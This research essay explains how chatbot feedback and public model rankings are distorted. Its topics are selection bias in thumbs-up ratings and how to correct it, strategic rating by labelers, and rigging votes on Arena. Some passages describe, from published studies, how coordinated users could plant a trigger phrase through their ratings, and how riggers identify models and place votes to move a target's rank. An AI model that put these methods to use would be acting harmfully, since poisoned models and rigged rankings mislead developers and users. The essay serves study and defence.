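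Differences between topics can also interfere with what a reward model learns. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative labels varied widely between uses of Meta's chat characters, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Their reward models could therefore predict ratings from the type of task instead of the quality of the answer. The models also relied too much on how satisfied the user had sounded earlier in the conversation. These signals predict ratings well but don't show whether the latest answer was good.

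Han and colleagues raised the share of hearts in the training data, but this doesn't remove the distortion. Going from 0.1 to 10 percent gives the model more positive examples to learn from, but it multiplies the predicted odds of a heart by about 111 for every message, so the toast still outranks the recipe.

### Inverse propensity weighting

A company could undo the distortion if it knew each rating's *propensity*, the probability that the rating gets into the log. Inverse propensity weighting weights each rating by one divided by its propensity. In the opening example, a thumbs up has a propensity of 0.005 and counts 200 times, and a thumbs down has a propensity of 0.04 and counts 25 times. The 4,000 thumbs up then stand for 800,000 conversations and the 8,000 thumbs down for 200,000, which gives the correct 80 percent. This works on average because a rating that appears with probability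 $p$ and counts $1/p$ times has an expected count of one.

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, brought this method from survey statistics and medicine to recommender systems. They started with 100,000 film ratings and used a model to fill in the missing ones, to get a complete set they could treat as the truth. They then revealed about 5 percent of it, favoring high ratings as real users do, and used that part to evaluate sets of predictions with deliberate faults. One set mistook some one-star films for five-star films, and another confused four-star films with five-star ones, a less serious mistake. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, respectively. A plain average over the revealed ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, making the first set look far better when it was actually worse, because one-star ratings rarely appeared. With propensity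 weights, the estimates matched the true errors.

In that test, Schnabel and colleagues knew the propensities because they had chosen them. A company that decides which advertisements to show also knows them. When users decide what to rate, the company has to assume the propensities, and the corrected average depends on those assumptions. If it assumes click rates of 0.8 and 1.6 percent, the same 12,000 ratings give 50 percent satisfaction. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes estimating propensities under selection bias as an open problem.

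Rough propensities can still be better than none. Suppose the company gets the satisfied users' rate right but believes that dissatisfied users click 2 percent of the time instead of 4. The thumbs down then stand for 400,000 conversations, and estimated satisfaction is 800,000 out of 1,200,000, or 67 percent. That is too low, but much closer to the truth than the unweighted 33 percent. (This calculation divides by the sum of the weights instead of the known number of conversations, which usually reduces noise but adds a small bias.) In Schnabel and colleagues' film data, weighting never did worse than the plain average, even when they estimated the propensities badly. But all of their estimates came from a model of the right form. A company that guessed wrongly which group clicks more would make its error larger.

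Every propensity must also be above zero. If some users never click, weighting cannot account for them, and the company has to assume that they resemble users who do. Very small propensities are a problem too. A rating with a propensity of 1 in 10,000 counts 10,000 times, so a few unusual people can greatly change the result.

Schnabel and colleagues also tested the method on real ratings. They trained one model with propensity weights and one without, and measured how well each predicted ratings of randomly chosen items. On the Yahoo songs, weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. On a smaller set, in which 290 paid participants shopped for a coat and then rated coats, the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09.

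The two tests estimated propensities differently, which may explain part of this gap. For the coats, the researchers predicted who rates what from observable traits such as age, location and the type of coat. That corrects only for selection that the traits explain. For the songs, they used Bayes' rule to let the propensity depend on the rating itself:

$$P(\text{rated} \mid \text{rating}) = \frac{P(\text{rating} \mid \text{rated}) \times P(\text{rated})}{P(\text{rating})}$$

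Both terms in the numerator can be computed from the log. The denominator is how common each rating would be if everyone rated everything. To estimate it, 5 percent of the ratings of randomly chosen songs, about 2,700, were set aside. For a chatbot with only two ratings, the denominator gives the true satisfaction rate, which is what the company wants to know. The company would therefore need the average before it could use the formula to estimate it. The formula is still useful for training, because a small random sample can supply the weights for a much larger set of volunteered ratings.

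*CausalRM* applies propensity weights to reward models for language models and also corrects for ratings that users enter by mistake. It reports a 49.2 percent gain on WildGuardMix, a safety benchmark. It defines propensity as the probability that a user gives feedback on a particular response. If that probability depends only on the response, satisfied and dissatisfied readers of the same answer get the same weight. The weights then don't correct for the difference in how often these readers click, which caused the whole error in the opening example.

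Ranking models from users' votes between two answers requires similar assumptions. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) assumes that every pair of models has some chance of getting a vote and that, for similar prompts, the chance of a vote doesn't depend on which answer the user prefers. A company can satisfy the first assumption by showing random pairs, but it can't ensure the second. If the second fails, the votes alone may not determine the ranking.

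### Reweighting by topic

Companies usually can't observe satisfaction, but they can see what conversations are about, so they can reweight feedback by topic, which pollsters call post-stratification. They group conversations by topic, calculate the share of thumbs up in each group, and average these shares, weighting each by how common its topic is in the traffic.

Suppose that 80 percent of a chatbot's million conversations are practical and 20 percent are personal. Practical conversations satisfy 85 percent of users and personal ones 60 percent, so overall satisfaction is 80 percent. Users rate 0.5 percent of practical conversations and 3 percent of personal ones, whether or not they are satisfied. This produces 4,000 practical ratings with 3,400 thumbs up, and 6,000 personal ratings with 3,600 thumbs up. The raw score is 70 percent because personal conversations supply most of the ratings.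 Weighting each topic's score by its share of traffic gives $0.8 \times 85 + 0.2 \times 60 = 80$ percent.

The correction is complete because, within each topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to click. If the topics and satisfaction rates stay the same but the click rates return to those of the opening example, 0.5 percent for satisfied users and 4 percent for dissatisfied ones, the log again contains 4,000 thumbs up and 8,000 thumbs down. Thumbs up make up 41 percent of practical ratings and 16 percent of personal ones. Weighting these shares by traffic gives 36 percent, which closes 3 points of the 47-point gap between the raw average and the true satisfaction rate.

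Finer topics might work better if they separate situations that tend to annoy people from those that don't. But each topic would have fewer ratings, and no topic label can separate the user who got the right flour figure from the user who got the wrong one.

### Adding knowledge of how people click

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) of Cisco, in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested how far assumptions about clicking can close the remaining gap. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored language models' answers from 1 to 10. They counted scores of 7 or more as satisfactory, which made true quality 62.5 percent. They then grouped the prompts by meaning into 18 topics and discarded the 49 percent of interactions that fitted none.

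The users in this study were simulated. For each topic, the simulator gave satisfied users a click rate between 2 and 12 percent and multiplied that rate by a factor for dissatisfied users. The factor varied by topic, up to a set maximum. The study then estimated the true quality from the simulated clicks. The table shows how many percentage points each estimate was off.

| Maximum ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied clicking | Raw average | Reweighted by topic | With prior knowledge of clicking |
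|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3:1 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10:1 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30:1 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The abstract puts the raw average's error at 25 to 43 points over this range, but the paper's detailed results start at 2.5. With prior knowledge, the error stayed between 4 and 13 points. Without it, the statistical models the researchers tried at a maximum ratio of 10:1, including some that allowed for dissatisfied users clicking more, were off by 22 to 33 points.

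Morandi and Viswanathan attribute the failures to having more unknowns than observed numbers. For each topic, the log contains only the counts of thumbs up and thumbs down, but there are three unknowns: the satisfaction rate and the click rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. This is the same ambiguity as in the opening example, repeated 18 times. Their solution is to have the model assume that satisfied users click about 7 percent of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to click, with a wide margin around both figures. The model makes no such assumption about the satisfaction rate.

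Whether this would work on a real product depends on where the two figures come from. The 7 percent is exactly the middle of the range the simulator drew its click rates from, so the model had an unusually good starting estimate. For real products, the researchers suggest deriving the figures from the shares of conversations that get a thumbs up and a thumbs down, assuming for this step that about half of users are satisfied. They argue that the margins are wide enough to absorb the error if the true share of satisfied users is between 30 and 70 percent.

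The opening example falls outside that range. Its log has thumbs up on 0.4 percent of conversations and thumbs down on 0.8 percent. The suggested calculation doubles the thumbs-up share to get a click rate of 0.8 percent for satisfied users, and divides 0.8 by 0.4 to get a ratio of 2. Those are the click rates from the second row of the first table, where satisfaction is 50 percent. The true ratio of 8 is still possible under the model, but it lies more than two standard deviations from the assumed ratio, so the satisfaction estimate would be pulled toward 50 percent when the true value is 80 percent. The assumed ratio can also be too high. At 1:1, dissatisfied users were no more likely to click than satisfied ones, and assuming that they were made the estimate worse than the raw average.

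In 50 simulated repetitions at 10:1, the method's 95 percent intervals always contained the true value. A model that corrected only for topic gave intervals about 6 points wide, and none contained the true value. But the better method's intervals were typically 40 points wide, far too wide to show whether a new version had improved satisfaction by 3 points. The researchers also couldn't have picked the better method by checking how well each predicted the feedback, because the two were almost tied on that test, even though the better method was off by 8 points and the other by 26.

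The simulation was also easier than reality in some ways. About 17 percent of its interactions received feedback at the 10:1 setting, and every simulated click reported the user's opinion correctly. Morandi and Viswanathan also cite a real product whose ratings suggested 34 percent quality, when they put the true figure at 83 percent. That case comes from a 2025 filing by Morandi and S. Gupta that describes the method. The paper calls the 83 percent "recovered", so it appears to be a result of the correction rather than an independent check on it.

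### Asking a random sample

The surest correction is to ask for ratings in randomly chosen conversations instead of relying on volunteers. If 400 users reply and 80 percent are satisfied, the 95 percent margin of error is about 4 points, whereas the estimate from the 12,000 volunteered clicks was off by 47 points.

This assumes that the people who are asked will answer, but many won't. Suppose the company asks 2,000 users, of whom 1,600 are satisfied, and that 20 percent of the satisfied and 30 percent of the dissatisfied reply. It gets 320 positive and 120 negative answers, or 73 percent satisfaction, which is 7 points too low. The error was 47 points with volunteered ratings. It is smaller here because asking users directly reduced the ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied response rates from 8 to 1.5. The bias formula still applies to solicited ratings, so the company should try to persuade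 reluctant users to reply instead of simply asking more people.

Results also depend on when the company asks for feedback and how it chooses whom to ask. A question that appears only at the end of a long conversation misses everyone who gave up after the first answer. Choosing users at random gives someone who visits once a month the same weight as someone who visits ten times a day, while choosing conversations at random gives the frequent visitor far more. Either can be right, depending on whether the company wants to know about its users or its answers. For training, asking about a randomly chosen message helps because it stops praise from concentrating on goodbyes, but it doesn't help with users who haven't yet discovered that the answer was wrong.

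A random sample is too small to train a large reward model, but it can make the volunteered ratings usable. If it shows that users are satisfied with 80 percent of conversations, with a margin of error of 4 points, the company can work out from its log that satisfied users click about 0.5 percent of the time and dissatisfied users between 3.3 and 5 percent. It can then weight its 12,000 clicks to correct for this difference. Meng likewise recommends giving small, high-quality samples far more weight than their size suggests when combining them with larger ones. The company would need a new random sample for each version of the model, because a change of tone like the one that raised the score from 33 to 39 percent would also make the old click rates wrong.

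## Users who rate strategically to steer a system

Suppose a chatbot has five users, and its developer asks them how long answers should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. All five reply, so there is no selection bias. They want lengths of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and the developer adopts the mean, 5. If the last user reports 10 instead of 8, the mean rises to 5.4, which is closer to the 8 that user wants. *Strategic rating* means choosing a rating for its effect on the system instead of reporting one's true opinion.

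The exaggeration would achieve nothing if the developer adopted the median, the middle report in order of size. The median of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 10 is still 5. The last user could change it only by reporting less than 5, which would make answers shorter.

Exaggeration doesn't always change the mean. If everyone exaggerates, the users who want 2 and 4 report 0, those who want 6 and 8 report 10, and the mean is still 5, although the developer will think that users disagree far more than they do. If only some users exaggerate, the honest ones can lose out. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) makes the same point about matching systems, such as those that assign students to schools, where participants who understand the rules gain and honest or poorly informed ones lose.

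### Rules that make honesty the best strategy

A rule for combining opinions is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Let $f$ be the rule, $t_i$ the true opinion of user $i$, $s_i$ any other report that user could make, $s_{-i}$ the reports of everyone else, and $u_i$ how much user $i$ likes the result. The rule is strategyproof if, for every user and every set of reports,

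$$u_i\big(f(t_i, s_{-i})\big) \ge u_i\big(f(s_i, s_{-i})\big)$$

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that very few voting rules are strategyproof. Their theorem covers rules that take each voter's ranking of the options and choose one winner without using chance. If at least three options can win and voters may hold any ranking, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favorite always wins. With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof, because voting against your favorite can only hurt it.

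Users can gain by voting dishonestly between two chatbot answers because a reward model combines votes on many pairs. Suppose a company compares concise, detailed and rambling answers. Three users like concise answers best and detailed ones second, two users have the opposite order, and all five like rambling answers least. If everyone votes honestly on every pair, concise answers get 8 votes, detailed ones 7 and rambling ones none. If the two users who prefer detailed answers also vote for rambling answers over concise ones, concise answers fall to 6 votes and detailed ones win with 7. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes would put the styles in the same order. Counting votes across all pairs is a voting rule called the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes preference tuning as implicitly using this rule, which can give people who know about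 it a reason to misreport.

The theorem doesn't apply to the median because the median doesn't have to handle every possible ranking. Preferences are assumed to be single-peaked, meaning that each user has an ideal length and likes answers less the further they are from it in either direction. A user who likes very short and very long answers but hates medium ones would violate this assumption. Real answers also differ in many ways besides length, so a company can't simply order them on one scale and take the middle one.

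Even under strategyproof rules, people sometimes misreport in laboratory experiments, perhaps because they don't understand or trust the rules.

### Strategic labelers in preference tuning

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when labelers, the people who compare answers, want the trained model to suit their own preferences. In their setup, each labeler's satisfaction is a weighted sum of an answer's features. The training method estimates each labeler's weights from their votes and chooses the answers with the highest total satisfaction across labelers.

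In one of their examples, which the table puts in terms of friendliness and brevity, one of two labelers cares only about friendliness and the other only about brevity. A balanced answer scores 0.5 on both features, and a chatty answer scores 0.75 on friendliness and 0 on brevity.

| | Balanced answer | Chatty answer |
|---|---|---|
| Friendliness labeler, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Brevity labeler, honest | 0.5 | 0 |
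| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Friendliness labeler, pretending to dislike brevity | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total with the pretense | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The pretense makes the chatty answer win, which raises the friendliness labeler's satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.75 but lowers true total satisfaction from 1 to 0.75.

The loss can be much larger. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic labeler can destroy almost all the value of the result. Suppose every labeler but one cares about accuracy, and nobody cares about emoji. That one labeler likes a trace of friendliness that appears only in an inaccurate answer full of emoji. By pretending to love emoji as strongly as the method allows, the labeler can make that answer win, even though it is nearly worthless to everyone.

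However, their proof uses an extreme case in which the honest labelers' preferences are so mild that one feigned preference slightly outweighs all of them combined. The method they analyze also estimates each labeler's preferences separately, whereas ordinary preference tuning pools votes without regard to who cast them.

Requiring strategyproofness can also sharply reduce labelers' total satisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to show that, with $k$ labelers, any strategyproof method will in some cases achieve no more than $1/k$ of the best possible total. Suppose one labeler likes answer A best and B almost as much, while all the others like B and get nothing from A. A method that always follows the first labeler chooses A and produces one unit of satisfaction, when B would have produced almost $k$. Choosing at random which labeler to follow doesn't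 remove the limit.

Their own method leaves labelers a small incentive to lie in exchange for better results. It estimates each labeler's weights with a margin of uncertainty and takes the median weight for each feature across labelers. Training then looks for the model that performs best under the least favorable medians consistent with the votes. The method assumes that developers can adjust every feature independently, for example by making answers friendlier without making them longer. If the weights were known exactly, training would set each feature to its maximum or minimum depending on the sign of its median weight, and labelers who lied could only push a feature away from what they wanted.

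In practice, votes give only noisy estimates of the weights, which leaves some room for manipulation. With $d$ features and $n$ votes from each labeler, the most a labeler can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so four times as many votes halve the limit. The limit also depends on how well the labeler's comparisons cover the possible models. The loss in total satisfaction has a bound of the form

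$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$$

with constants and logarithms left out. Adding labelers reduces the first term but increases the second. Doubling the number of labelers requires four times as many votes from each to keep the second term the same. That may be feasible for a small team of paid annotators, but most users of a chatbot rate almost nothing.

The bound also relies on the median approaching the average as the group grows, which may not happen when opinions are skewed. If 60 of 100 users like emoji slightly (a weight of 1) and 40 dislike them strongly (a weight of −5), the median is 1 and the average is −1.4. The median rule would add emoji, although users would be more satisfied in total without them.

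### Pooled votes and checkable answers

Pooling votes may leave less room for manipulation than these results suggest. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a model that chooses between two answers with the probabilities its reward scores imply. It proves that training on pooled votes affects each person's average welfare as if the model settled every question by picking a labeler at random and following that labeler's choice. Under such a lottery, labelers have no reason to lie, because they would want their real preference to count if they were picked.

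The result assumes that the prompts in training match those in use, that satisfaction is again a weighted sum of features, and that people always vote for the answer they prefer. If people instead vote as randomly as the Bradley-Terry formula implies, they can benefit from exaggerating their preferences. For example, someone who likes an answer only slightly better might choose it 60 percent of the time when voting honestly, but would gain by choosing it every time.

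This is consistent with the example of concise and rambling answers, where the company always used the style with the most votes, so the two users could vote for rambling answers without ever receiving one. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, those users would sometimes get the rambling answers they voted for. The incentive to misreport is therefore likely to grow as training pushes a model harder toward the highest-scoring answer.

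Random choice can also produce poor results, especially when a small group has a strong preference and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. The researchers tested how much this matters on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The strategyproof lottery lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare in all four datasets. But some of the 2,387 people who compared chatbot answers did worse under the lottery than if the model had chosen between answers at random.

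*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) covers questions with a correct answer. In its example, drivers tell a navigation app whether a road is congested, and sensors in the road later show who was right. The app gives more weight to people whose reports have been accurate, which makes honesty the best way to gain influence. Hao and Duan prove that the app's total extra error, compared with following the most accurate person from the start, grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average extra error per round shrinks toward zero.

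With the median, this total error can keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds, because the most accurate person never gets full weight. When preferences are single-peaked, though, no group of users can misreport together and get a median that all its members like better. Accuracy weights don't help with questions of taste, since no sensor can measure how long an answer should be.

### An experiment with music listeners

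These proofs show when users would gain from rating strategically, but not whether they do. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they built. They recruited 750 people online and analyzed data from 657, after excluding participants with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behavior.

Participants went through two five-minute sessions in which they could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose the songs at random, so the participants' actions didn't affect what came next. Only the instructions differed between groups. The researchers told half the participants that they would receive personalized recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would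 give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. A third group received no such information.

People who thought the algorithm tracked their likes and dislikes rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 among those who thought it tracked their listening time. Participants who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't. They also skipped more songs within the first five seconds, apparently to get through more music and give more feedback.

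Some participants may have done what the instructions seemed to suggest. That could explain why people clicked "like" more after hearing that likes mattered. It is less likely to explain the effect of promising people recommendations, because the promise didn't mention any button and each participant saw only one version of it. That effect was also larger among people who used music services more than once a week, who probably cared more about good recommendations (4.7 extra ratings, compared with 1.5 among the rest).

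The experiment shows that people submit more ratings when they expect to benefit, but the extra ratings could all have been honest.

A survey after the experiment provides better evidence of false ratings. One participant hated a song by the band Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs up to get more punk, explaining that "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm." Others said they withheld likes from songs they enjoyed because they didn't want similar music to fill their feeds. About 47 percent of participants described steering algorithms in everyday life. That figure is rough, because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten sessions, and its results varied with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

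Strategic rating, like a warmer tone, can raise a new version's likes without making it better. Cen and colleagues point out that users might give a new recommendation algorithm more likes because they enjoy its choices less and are trying to steer it toward something else.

### One vote among millions

A listener on a music service has a clear reason to steer its recommendations, because the service uses that listener's clicks to choose their next songs. A thumbs up on a chatbot's answer, however, mostly helps train a model that everyone shares. With a million users instead of five, one user changing a report from 8 to 10 would raise the mean answer length by 0.000002. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues likewise argue in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023) that individuals on large platforms contribute too little data to change a model systematically on their own.

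This is a good reason to doubt that many people calculate how to mislead a chatbot. By the same reasoning, nobody would give honest feedback to improve a chatbot either, but many of the ChatGPT users Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed said they wrote comments to contribute to AI development. People who believe their honest ratings matter may also believe that exaggerated ratings would.

One person can also have more influence than the total number of users suggests. Suppose a chatbot sends 20,000 replies a month in a small language, and 0.1 percent of them receive a heart, as on Meta AI. A user who gives five hearts would then account for a quarter of the month's 20. The effect on the model depends on how much it relies on feedback in other languages when scoring answers in this one. Propensity weights can increase such a user's influence further.

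Personalization removes the dilution. If a chatbot adapts to each user's own ratings, a single click may noticeably change the answers that user gets later. But the change mainly affects the person who clicked, so the conflict between users largely disappears.

### How large a group needs to be

Organized users can achieve what individuals can't. Hardt and colleagues model a group that makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the people whose data a company trains on. The group agrees on how its members will change their data, so the company sees the mixture

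$$\mathcal{P} = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}^* + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{P}_0$$

where $\mathcal{P}^*$ describes the group's altered data and $\mathcal{P}_0$ the data people would ordinarily supply. The *critical mass* is the smallest $\alpha$ with which the group can reach its goal.

Suppose a group of freelancers wants a platform's classifier to label them as web developers whenever their resumes contain an unusual symbol. Before the platform trains the classifier, the members insert the symbol into their resumes and list web development as their skill. The classifier learns the connection because most of the resumes with that symbol come from the group. If the classifier makes the best possible prediction from its data, the share of resumes that get the desired label once the symbol is added is at least

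$$1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi$$

Here $\xi$ is how often the symbol occurs in ordinary resumes, and $\Delta$, which is at most 1, measures how strongly those resumes point to a different label. If the symbol appears in one ordinary resume in a thousand and $\Delta$ is 1, the formula guarantees that a group of 1 percent will succeed at least 90 percent of the time. If the symbol appears in one in ten, the formula gives no guarantee for a group of that size.

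Hardt and colleagues tested this on almost 30,000 real resumes from a freelancing platform, using 25,000 of them to train a language model to predict up to ten skills from each resume. They inserted a rare dash every 20 words as the symbol. When they changed both the text and the skill labels, altering fewer than 125 resumes, or 0.5 percent of the training data, let them control the model's predictions. When they changed only the text of resumes that already had the desired label, they needed to alter about 10 percent of the resumes with that label, or 1 to 5 percent of all training data. Even then, they could reliably get the skill onto the model's list but not to the top.

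Chatbot users control both what they write and how they rate the answer, so they resemble freelancers who can change both text and labels. A group could include an unusual phrase in its prompts and give a thumbs up only to answers in a certain style. If the experiment's result carried over to chatbots, the model would learn to use that style when a prompt contained the phrase, and other users wouldn't notice. Changing answers to common questions would be much harder, because the group's ratings would have to compete with everyone else's. The experiment used a classifier, though, so it doesn't show how many users it would take to change a chatbot.

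Groups also have to persuade people to take part. If joining costs effort and outsiders share in the benefits, each person would prefer to let others do the work. In Hardt and colleagues' model, members receive the full benefit $S(\alpha)$ and pay a cost $c$, while outsiders receive a fraction $\gamma$ of the benefit for free. Joining is worthwhile if

$$S(\alpha) > \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

If the cost is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, self-interested people will join only once the group's benefit exceeds 0.4. After that, the group can keep growing without outside help.

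Fan communities show that very large groups can overcome this problem. For *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, Zhang (2024) spent two years studying online fan activities and 43 core fans who regularly organized campaigns aimed at platforms' algorithms. These organizers mobilized millions of other fans. They worked with them to figure out how the algorithms behaved, persuaded them to act, and adapted the campaigns to different platforms and cultures. When Taylor Swift released a new recording of the album *Fearless* in 2021, fans shared tips on how to make the old version disappear, according to a news report listed in *Sync or Sink* (2025). These accounts document the organizing but don't measure how much it changed what the algorithms recommended.

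### When steering is legitimate

The listener who pressed "like" on a song they hated misreported their opinion of the song but indicated fairly accurately what music they wanted to hear. The player had no button for requesting more punk without also endorsing that song. When a system offers only a few ways to respond, users may have to rate strategically to communicate what they want.

Users' interests can also conflict with the company's. Hardt and colleagues regard coordinated changes to data as a legitimate way for people to pursue their own interests, and point to freelance workers whose pay and hours depend on algorithms they have little power over. They also mention social media users who share screenshots of harmful posts instead of the posts themselves, so that the platform's algorithm won't wrongly count the shares as approval and promote the posts. These workers and social media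 users have different aims from someone who rigs a public ranking of models or tries to make a chatbot dangerous, though the technical methods can be similar.

Users who rate strategically with good intentions can still harm others. When the fifth user moves the average answer length to 5.4, the users who want 2, 4 and 5 all get answers further from the length they want. A fan campaign that moves one artist up a list of recommendations moves others down, including artists whose listeners never organized.

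Developers can sometimes remove the reason to exaggerate. If each of the five users had their own length setting, the one who wants 8 could choose 8. That won't work for decisions that must be the same for everyone, such as which dangerous requests a chatbot should refuse.

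## Rigging votes on public model rankings

A developer can gain a great deal from moving its model up a public ranking, so it has more reason to rig votes than an ordinary user, who gains almost nothing from one dishonest rating among millions. The best-known ranking of language models began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena.

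### How Arena ranks models

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two randomly chosen models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote, and later votes on the same answers don't count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Arena fits the Bradley-Terry formula to all the counted votes and converts the results to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. A model that scores 100 points more than another should win 64 percent of their contests, and one that scores 10 points more should win 51.4 percent. Many models score within a few points of each other, so a small change in score can move a model several places.

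Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Leaderboard Hacking* that rankings affect which models people use, how much publicity developers get, and ultimately their funding and revenue. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that every major AI lab uses Arena and that its paid evaluation service has annualized revenue of $100 million. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to HedgeCo's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). People without a model of their own can also profit from a change in rank by betting on it. Struct's *Will Mistral AI have the top AI model on December 31* lists a market, with a volume of $447,000, on which company would have Arena's top score at the end of 2025.

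### Why hiding the names is weak protection

To promote a particular model, a voter has to know when it is one of the two being compared. Arena throws out votes if an answer reveals the model's name, but it can't remove a model's habits of wording and length. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested 22 models and found that simple statistics about word use could distinguish most of them from the others with over 95 percent accuracy. Developers can recognize their own models even more easily.

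Identifying the exact model behind an answer is harder. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, trained a classifier that picked the right model out of 25 about 79 percent of the time. Fleisig and colleagues' method was right more than 80 percent of the time for most models with downloadable weights, but only 40 to 50 percent of the time for OpenAI's models, where guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time.

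### How a vote on two other models can help a third

The obvious way to rig the ranking is to vote for the target model whenever it appears and skip all other contests. This takes few votes, but the rigger has to go through many contests to cast them. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to fourth took 322 votes over 18,000 contests, and reaching first place took 3,127 votes over 206,000 contests.

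A rigger can save time by also voting when the target is absent, because Arena calculates all the scores together. Suppose three models have each played the other two 100 times. The leader beat the weakest model 60 to 40, the target beat the weakest model 55 to 45, and the leader and the target split their contests evenly. With the average set at zero, the leader scores 23 points, the target 12 and the weakest model −35. If a rigger adds 20 votes for the weakest model over the leader, the leader falls to −1 and the weakest model rises to −11. The target moves into first place with the same 12 points, although it received no new votes.

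This is the same tactic as voting for rambling answers over concise ones to help detailed answers win. Fleisig and colleagues likewise trace the weakness to the Bradley-Terry model's link with the Borda count. Votes on other models can also change the target's score, because its past wins count for more if the models it beat are rated higher.

### How many votes it takes

Min and colleagues compared the two strategies on an offline copy of Arena's records, which held about 1.7 million votes on 129 models. They treated 90 percent of the votes as history and used the rest to simulate other people voting alongside the rigger. The table gives average results for six models that started at an average rank of 92. The runs it covers had no other voters, and the rigger always knew which models had written the answers.

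| Contests the rigger saw | Places gained by voting only on the target | Places gained by voting in every contest |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 22 |

The target appears in only about 310 of 20,000 contests, so the first strategy gains more per vote and the second gains more per contest. Min and colleagues report in their abstract that hundreds of votes can raise a model's rank. When the rigger voted in every contest, these six models needed an average of about 1,000 votes to gain each place over the first 5,000 contests and about 2,300 over 50,000, so a few hundred votes are probably enough only for a model just behind the one ranked above it.

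Voting in every contest raised the target by 5 or 6 places, even when the target never appeared in them. The strategy still worked when the rigger couldn't identify the models in half the contests, though the gain fell from 10 places to between 4 and 6. Adding 100,000 votes from other people lowered the target by about one place.

Models near the top were much harder to move. Min and colleagues tested 22 other models, ranked between 3rd and 64th. Voting in every contest raised them by only about two places on average, and GPT-4o mini, in fourth place, didn't move. In a more realistic test, with 25 models and a classifier that sometimes misidentified them, a rigger with the full voting history raised models by an average of five places, and one who knew only the public scores raised them by three.

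Fleisig and colleagues used a smaller set of just over 100,000 real Arena votes on 55 models. They compared a compute-heavy method, which recalculates the scores to choose each vote, with a fixed rule that needs no recalculation. With at most 10,000 rigged votes, the recalculation method raised models by up to 20 places and the fixed rule by up to 15. The fixed rule worked better near the top, where it could bring 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the recalculation method. A gain of two or three places typically took fewer than 2,000 votes. Models just below a cluster of close competitors were the easiest to move.

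These figures would be much higher on Arena's main text ranking, which has over 5 million votes. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of rigged votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes, so a gain that takes 2,000 rigged votes in their data would take about 100,000 on the main ranking. But Arena's rankings for coding and search are closer in size to their test set, which makes them easier to rig.

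Fleisig and colleagues also raised models' ranks without any dishonest votes. They added copies of real contests in a language that suited the target model, and Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th with extra contests in Hungarian. A filter for dishonest votes would not detect this, because the rigging is a deliberate selection bias in the prompts. Submitting extra copies of other models to the ranking raised some targets by up to 15 places, and combining this with chosen prompts raised one by 45.

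Rankings can be fragile even when nobody rigs them. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing a few votes can change the order of the top models, and that rankings for images, web design and search are similarly unstable. Min and colleagues found that top models barely move, but the two findings are compatible because nearly tied models can swap places with little change in their estimated quality.

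### Has anyone rigged the live ranking?

Huang, Min, Fleisig and their respective colleagues all ran simulations on past votes. None of them tried to change the live ranking, so their results cannot show how many rigged votes would get past Arena's defenses. In January 2025, Arena said in a note to Huang and colleagues' paper that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, since successful rigging might go unnoticed.

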